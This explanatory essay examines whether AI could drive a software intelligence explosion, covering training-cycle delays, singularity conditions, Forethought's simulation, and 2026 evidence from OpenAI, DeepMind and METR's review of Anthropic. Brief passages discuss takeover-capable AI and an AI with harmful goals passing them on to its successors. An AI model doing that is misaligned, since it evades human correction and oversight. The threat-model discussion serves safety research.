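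## How fast the loop can turn, and why speed matters

A better training method doesn't improve any AI until a developer trains a model with it, so each cycle of the software loop takes time, however strong the loop is. This delay limits how suddenly an explosion could happen, and it is much longer for improvements to chips than for improvements to software.

### Delays from seconds to decades

According to Forethought, training a new frontier model took about three months in 2025, and fine-tuning an existing one took much less time. Better chip technology takes many months to have much effect, because manufacturers have to fit it into their factories and then produce enough chips. New factories take years to build. Ord gives an even wider range, from the seconds an AI agent needs to redesign the tools around it to the decades it might take to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography,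 the technique that prints the most advanced chips.

Chips can be slow to arrive even after a company announces them. The commentator Vladimir Nesov expects that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 system, announced for 2027, will not reach most of its eventual volume until 2029.

Three months may now be too low an estimate for the length of a training run. Using data on 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, runs lasted seven or eight months by the end of 2026. So the main delay in the software loop has been getting longer, while an explosion would require it to get shorter.

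Epoch AI also calculates that training runs longer than about 8.6 months are not worthwhile. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late and use better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve exponentially at a rate g per year, a run of L years yields effective compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware improves 1.35× a year, g is about 1.4 and the best L is about 8.6 months.

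By the same formula, if algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would be about 32 days. Long runs make sense at today's pace, but companies would have good reason to shorten them during an explosion.

Because of these delays, Forethought expects a software explosion to come before the other kinds, even if AI took over all three kinds of work on the same day. Suppose a software cycle takes three months, a chip cycle one year and a new factory three years. Software would have gone through four generations by the time the first AI-designed chips arrive, and twelve by the time the first factory opens. If software can sustain the loop, it would account for most of the early progress.

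AI will probably not take over all three at the same time, and Forethought expects it to take over software first here too, because AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate training data from their work. Much of the knowledge needed to make chips belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on from master to apprentice, and testing a new idea requires physical experiments.

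### The cost of retraining

A three-month training run is long if software is supposed to double every few weeks. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether training time would stop the acceleration.

Davidson argues that developers can use some of their software gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. His rough median estimate is that software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To keep training from becoming the bottleneck, developers need a sixth doubling, which they use to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger in extreme scenarios where one doubling of software would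 otherwise be enough to double the pace, because retraining raises the number to two.

This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training runs still last 100 days. With one set of assumptions, software in the model reaches infinity after five months if developers can apply each improvement immediately, and after 16 months if they have to retrain. If training runs last 30 days at the start, the version with retraining takes ten months. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs last a month or less when it begins, or large gains come from improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient inference.

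Training is also only part of the cycle. In early 2025, frontier releases were one to two years apart, although each training run took about three months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to produce data. Producing data may become harder once AI surpasses people, since human experts could no longer supply better examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would then have to create better data itself, which would slow the loop but not stop it.

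The full cycle is hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress in some analyses. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

### When cycles add up to a singularity

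In a model with no delay, a capability A that starts at 1 and grows at the rate dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time. Ord applies this kind of rule once per cycle instead. If each cycle adds A² to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability stays finite at every date if the cycles have a fixed length.

According to Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

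- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time, even though there are infinitely many of them.
- Capability grows without limit as the cycles continue.

Ord illustrates the first condition with an idea from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles the computers' speed. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers (2016) calls this a "speed explosion" because the machines think faster but not necessarily better.

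The table compares this case with three others. Speed doubles in every cycle, and the first cycle always takes two years.

| Length of successive cycles (years) | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
| 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, … (2/n) | 2× | 8× | 1,024× | 1 billion× |
| 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, … (three-month minimum) | 2× | 32× | 8,192× | 2 million× |
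| 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … | 2× | Infinite | – | – |

Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was less abrupt. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two once AI researchers matched the whole human computer science community. The model reached infinity after about 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spent on AI. He did not take this literally, and wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down.

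Shorter cycles matter more for a singularity than larger gains per cycle. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, so capability soon becomes unimaginably large. There is still no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. All the cycles together take about 100 years, so there is a singularity at the end of that period. Yet one year before it, the total gain is only about 460 times the gain from the first cycle. A singularity in a model therefore does not imply that progress is fast for most of the time before it.

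Growth can also be super-exponential without a singularity in a model with no delay at all. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A.

The growth rate is log A, so it keeps rising, but slowly. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second, 100 million in the third and 10^16 in the fourth. A squares every year but never becomes infinite. This might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. The 2/n row of the table shows the same kind of growth.

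In models without delays, only a narrow range of equations produces such growth. Once the delay is included, Ord considers it the default form of super-exponential growth, because developers are very unlikely to be able to make the cycles arbitrarily short. When an agent redesigns its own tools, the loop is already very short, but the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same, so it fails the second condition. Training better models could bring much larger gains, but it takes too long to meet the first condition.

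The third row of the table shows how a minimum cycle time turns an explosion back into exponential growth, at a faster rate than before. Speed grows 1.4× a year at first and 16× a year once cycles reach three months, and its growth is super-exponential only in the years between.

Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years, partly because developers can implement and test some improvements to an existing model within a day. One of Forethought's estimates is that software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude in total, which would take 40 days at that speed. How short the cycles can get and how much room for improvement is left therefore matter more in practice than whether growth is heading for a singularity.

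### How much progress could fit into a year

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought published the most detailed estimate of how fast and how large a software explosion would be. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

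The simulation starts when AI has just taken over all of the research. For each human researcher, there are 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so they supply 900 times as much labour. Physical compute stays constant. The simulation runs many times, each time drawing random values for four uncertain quantities and tracking software progress.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
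|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of overall progress at the old pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five researchers. They thought that so much extra labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and the geometric mean of their answers was 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so a fivefold overall speed-up implies a tenfold speed-up in software. Other methods mostly gave higher figures, but Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

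The room for improvement is more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated researchers would need 100 to a million times as much training computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then estimate how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. It might do so partly because people take in very little data for the size of their brains, which could account for a factor of 10 to 100,000.

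Software supplied half of past progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up that lasted a year would be enough, even if progress didn't accelerate further. The last column of the next table gives the odds if the initial pace continued, using Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up.

| Overall progress | Time | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial pace continued |
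|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because later acceleration in some runs offsets slowing in others. The 60% and 20% therefore mostly reflect the guess about the one-time jump when AI takes over. Acceleration makes a large difference only over the shorter period, when it doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible.

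Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers. The model leaves out pauses for people to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or deal with legal risks. Earlier AI may have found many of the easy improvements before full automation, which would make the explosion smaller. Allowing for retraining barely changes the results. When Davidson and Houlden let AI take over gradually, with more room for improvement and higher returns at the start, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

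The model also defines a "year of progress" by the 2020–2024 pace. If the faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026 comes largely from better software, part of the predicted speed-up may already have happened. An eightfold speed-up from the current pace would then be less likely than the simulation assumes.

Davidson and Houlden conclude more broadly that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as before, and might be ten times as fast, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works. That is much slower than the explosions lasting days or weeks that some earlier writers imagined, but still too fast for most institutions.

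### Why speed matters

People have worried about speed since the idea of a speed explosion was first proposed. Solomonoff listed inventions from the previous hundred years, including cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in one year. He noted that people had managed nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine history happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

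The danger comes from uneven acceleration, because if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare faster technology to slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. At ten times the normal rate of technological change, it is as if people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the first COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

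Safety research faces the same problem. Suppose a team needs six months to study how a new model behaves. If effective compute grows 10× a year, it will have grown about 3× by the time the team finishes. If each tenfold increase takes only a tenth of a year, it will have grown 100,000×, and the results may no longer apply to the models in use. AI can speed up safety research too, so the outcome depends on whether it speeds up safety or capabilities research more. Ord thinks it will probably speed up capabilities research more. This is plausible because AI is most useful where results are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether a model can be trusted.

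Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. At a normal pace, a moderately powerful model might cause a minor accident that prompts companies to fix the problem before more powerful models arrive. Ord warns that if capabilities jump much further between releases, there may be no such intermediate stage. An AI with harmful goals that worked on its own successors could also pass those goals on to all later models. This could happen at any speed, but people would have less time to notice if cycles were short.

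Gaps between competitors could also widen. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed models, or 8 points on its capabilities index. If the leaders progressed ten times as fast and the others stayed four months behind, the gap would be about 80 points. If the others used AI to catch up ten times as fast, they would be about 12 days behind and the gap would still be about 8 points. Speed is therefore most likely to concentrate power when one company can automate its research and keep its rivals from doing the same.

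Rapid software progress would also weaken rules that count chips or training compute. On the old trend, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by 1,000. If software alone supplied that gain, a model that once needed 100,000 chips might need only 100. The true reduction could be smaller, since methods that improve large models do not always improve small ones as much. But a fixed limit on chips would still allow much more powerful AI than it did when the rule took effect. Rules that limit the pace of progress would work better here. Ord mentions a monthly cap on capability gains and mandatory pauses at certain levels.

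### Danger without an explosion

None of these problems requires the growth rate to keep rising. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up in progress would bring many of the same dangers. Davidson and Houlden's results support this, since most of the chance of three years' progress in one year in their simulation comes from the initial jump.

Acceleration makes two problems worse. Institutions that have adapted to one pace soon face a faster one, and a lead of a few months becomes more valuable over time. But for anyone worried mainly about having too little time, the size of the initial jump matters at least as much as whether r is above 1.

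Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether AI capable of taking over the world could arrive before AI has expanded chip production more than tenfold. Assuming AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, they put the chance that this is feasible at 75% and the chance that it happens at 60%. Expanding chip production would give people outside the AI company time and influence. For example, if the company needed ASML to make chipmaking machines faster, ASML and the Dutch government could affect what happened next.

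A reply on the same page gives a 50% chance that a software-only singularity is feasible. If both estimates apply to the same futures, at least a third of the cases in which dangerous AI could come before the expansion involve no such singularity. For example, companies might buy many more of the chips that existing factories can make. Greenblatt and Mallen noted that AI used only about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so its share could double a few times without new factories.

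One commenter objects that chips, spending and algorithms have always grown together, and sees no reason for algorithms to start growing faster than the others just as AI becomes dangerous. Another criticises the definition of takeover-capable AI because it assumes that nobody else has powerful AI. On that assumption, a leading company or rival state might already qualify, since it would have a huge advantage over everyone else. The definition's author agrees that it is problematic. The 75% and 60% figures are therefore hard to interpret, but the question behind them is still useful because it concerns how much warning people would get, and its answer does not depend on the exact shape of the growth curve.

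### Slower loops and slower effects

A slower loop may matter more in the long run. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could add about 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute to the 12 or so from software. Making more chips could add another 5, or 14 if people eventually captured all the sun's energy. In one of its scenarios, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only after years of building factories. People would have much more time to prepare, but the eventual change could be larger than in a software explosion that soon ran out of improvements.

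The slower loops would also spread power differently. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, and could leave one company far ahead. Better chips require the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Expanding chip production favours countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Forethought thinks authoritarian governments may have an advantage here, so spreading power over more countries would not always be safer.

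Another reason to worry less about speed is that the rest of the world may change more slowly than AI laboratories do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and drug development and particle physics to speed up less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the view that even AI with general human-level ability may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and a pace that societies can adapt to.

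Slow adoption would give workers, schools and regulators more time, but it offers less protection against dangers that don't depend on adoption, since a company could misuse a model it had never released and a thief could steal one. The delay would also hide progress from outsiders. If a laboratory made three years of progress in one year while its products changed at the usual pace, outsiders would be judging AI by systems far weaker than those inside the laboratory.

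## Telling an explosion from faster exponential growth in the data

The first signs of an explosion would be in AI companies' internal records, and in the autumn of 2026 several companies released parts of theirs. Such records could support three findings, which are easy to confuse:

- A jump in pace: progress was steady at one rate and is now steady at a higher one.
- A rising growth rate: each doubling takes less time than the one before.
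- A self-sustaining rise: the growth rate would go on rising even if the company's chips and staff stayed fixed.

Only a self-sustaining rise counts as a software intelligence explosion. It is also the hardest to establish, because the leading companies keep buying chips and hiring. A chart of past progress can show a jump or a rising growth rate, but not what would have happened without the new chips and staff.

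### Acceleration without a feedback loop

More funding alone can make software's growth rate rise for years. Suppose a company's research effort and software efficiency both grow 3× a year, with r at 1 and λ at 0.6, and AI does none of the research. Investors then provide more money, and the company expands its staff and experimental compute fast enough for research effort to grow 10× a year. By the Jones equation, software efficiency is growing about 6× a year after one year and 8.6× a year after two, with the rate approaching 10× a year. This acceleration comes entirely from the extra funding. Once AI does the research, growth in chips can also make software's growth rate rise, even when r is below 1.

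Jumps are even easier to produce. Around the end of 2024, AI companies began training models to reason at length before answering, using much more reinforcement learning than before. Reinforcement learning had started from a small share of training compute, but a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it was quickly catching up with pretraining. If so, the acceleration would stop once it caught up, and the long-term trend would have moved forward by less than a year. Epoch AI found faster progress from about the end of 2024 on three of four measures. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

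Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a more recent case. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Although this resembles the effect of a feedback loop, Anthropic concluded from interviews with the people responsible that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, according to a statement quoted in the same article. More training compute probably contributed too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd pointed out that Mythos was a single data point and that the increase in compute behind it might be too large to repeat.

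Some apparent accelerations may not be real. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, twice the figure for the best model two months earlier. The confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Timothy Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

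### Google DeepMind: a steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

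This is evidence against a jump in pace at Google DeepMind up to October, and so against the two stronger findings there. AI may still have kept the pace from falling if ideas were getting harder to find.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are largely compatible, since AI can be a major cause of progress that is no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. He named a cause of the gains but gave no measurement of their pace, so his remark can't establish any of the three findings.

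Internal data on how staff use AI also give sceptics some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. This is a good reason to doubt those forecasts, but it is weak evidence about whether the pace of progress has changed, because progress can fall short of a forecast and still be faster than it was a year earlier.

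### OpenAI: a sevenfold change in slope

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November show a much sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them, and the line for the period since early 2026 falls about seven times as steeply as the earlier one. Both lines track a single measure of pretraining, how well models predict OpenAI's own code, so the sevenfold figure doesn't measure how much software progress sped up.

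The conversion from loss to effective compute depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows. This floor is above zero because even a perfect model could not predict code with certainty. OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-4 at about 0.91 and that of the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Suppose, as in typical scaling laws, that the distance to the floor is inversely proportional to effective compute to the power 0.15. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 20 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 80 times as much if it is 0.6. Since each further reduction also takes more effective compute than the last, the growth of effective compute in pretraining may have risen by even more than sevenfold.

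For AI progress as a whole, however, sevenfold is probably far too high. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which the loss does not capture. AI progress was therefore not slow during the slow period in the data. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the test set was small, and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected the older scores.

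If the change is real, the pace of pretraining jumped. Two straight lines can't show a growth rate that keeps rising, because each has a constant slope. Showing a sustained rise would take at least three successive periods, each steeper than the last, and the data include only 13 models.

OpenAI's explanation also counts against a self-sustaining rise so far, because it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But the company adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and it considers an avalanche of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027.

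### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI itself has raised the pace comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. METR's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

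With public models alone, as Mowshowitz points out, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress then continued at the old rate. The newer unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that account, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is good evidence that the pace jumped, but not yet that the growth rate keeps rising, because the comparison again has only two periods.

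METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share applies to the 0.9 increase in pace, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Infobae adds that 1.9 may overstate the change because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

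Even if the 80% figure is correct, it does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and a self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up without that growth. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, presumably assuming that Anthropic gets the chips it expects. METR is not confident in this judgement because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

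Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. She may well be right, but a company can cross that threshold without an explosion.

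### Forecasts built on the same evidence

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

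That estimate concerns the jump in pace. The claim that the pace will keep rising is a prediction from the authors' model, which may be right but has not been observed. The update also does not independently confirm METR's result, since Mowshowitz describes it in *Quickly, There's No Time* as a reaction to METR's report. He puts the chance of such AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

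Opinion has moved since August 2025, when experts in a METR pilot study cited by Cunningham and colleagues gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. Even that tripling would only be faster exponential growth, which is not enough to count as an explosion.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

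Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the loop directly. In their calibration, the loop sustains acceleration if the product of three quantities is above 1:

return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of software efficiency > 1.

The return to research, r, is 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort both grow 3× a year. For the last quantity they use 6.5, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index gains when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. This assumes that software gains work like extra compute. The loop then sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

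The 9% estimate comes from a 2026 survey in which engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

Both numbers are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows, and published estimates of that range from 1.5× to 10× a year. In the table, research effort always grows 3× a year.

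| Growth of software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× a year | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× a year | 1 | 15% |
| 10× a year | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% is already enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3× a year since companies began using AI agents heavily. If research effort grew 5× a year while software still grew 3×, the threshold would be about 23%.

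The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also comes from the documentation for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. Engineering is also only part of research. In *My picture of the present in AI*, a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering speeds up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, because research also needs experimental compute and other kinds of labour, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

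Counting code does not settle the matter either. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR infers that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. If research productivity had exactly doubled over the 16 points, it would have grown by about 4% per point.

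But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from the next point is what matters. In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Taken at face value, this doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

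Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that needs no surveys. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the gain per index point equals the share of the budget spent on running AI times the value of greater capability relative to more copies. Estimates of that value from older data range from roughly 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would have to take about half of the research budget to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it would have to take all of it. Almost no spending data are public, but either share seems unlikely for 2026. The calibration therefore suggests that the loop is getting stronger but probably can't yet sustain acceleration alone, though this estimate could be well off in either direction.

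### What a finite record cannot settle

Better data would narrow these ranges, but no record of past growth can show that progress is heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows about 310-fold in the first year and never becomes infinite. In the standard economic models, however, a rising growth rate of this kind means a singularity.

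After the same three months, growth could also settle at 30% a month, which would make the whole episode a transition to a faster exponential, or it could start rising more steeply and reach a singularity. If measurement error could put each monthly figure off by ten percentage points, steady growth of 20% a month would fit the data as well.

Ord explains that a singularity depends on the whole growth curve, so faster growth later can offset slow growth over one stretch. Measurements over a limited range therefore can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, but they are still evidence. An elasticity that is above 1, or that has been rising, makes a singularity more likely. How much shorter the cycles of the loop could become also matters.

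This limit applies more to singularities than to self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers could in principle show that, within the range they have observed, progress would speed up with chips and staff held fixed, but not how far the acceleration would continue beyond that range.

### What laboratories could publish

AI companies already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues make most of the requests in the table. Ord asks for generation times, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that scores for unreleased models are useful.

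| Data | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Training compute and test scores for models since 2024, including unreleased ones | How fast is software efficiency growing, and has its growth rate changed more than once? |
| Research spending over time, split between staff, experiments, running AI and data, with changes in prices | How much of the acceleration comes from larger inputs? |
| Trials that randomly assign older and newer models to research teams | How much research does an extra index point add? |
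| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How much would progress depend on people if staff numbers stopped growing? |
| Software efficiency at several scales of training | Would the gains continue if training runs stopped getting larger? |
| Generation times for pretraining and later training | How much faster can the loop turn? |

The randomised trials would probably help most, because they address the least certain part of the calibration. Two similar teams would get the same chips and the same deadline, but one would use last year's model and the other this year's. A difference in their results could not come from more compute or more people. Researchers would still need the spending and efficiency data to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, which the trials would not measure.

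METR's experiment with NanoGPT makes a simpler comparison, between the improvements AI and people achieve for the same money. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two are equal. AI is cheaper below it, and people are cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that six models had up to $10,000 each to spend, and their estimated horizons ran from zero to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a meaningful horizon. A company could repeat the test on its own training problems with each new model and publish only the dollar figures.

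Loss figures would be more useful if companies measured them on shared data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. A common test set would not fully solve this problem, since companies train on different mixtures of data, but it would make it easier to compare a change in one company's trend with the trends at other companies.

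Secrecy is the main obstacle. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a serious objection to publishing research methods, but a much weaker one to publishing budget shares, generation times or productivity trial results, which reveal little about how to build a better model.
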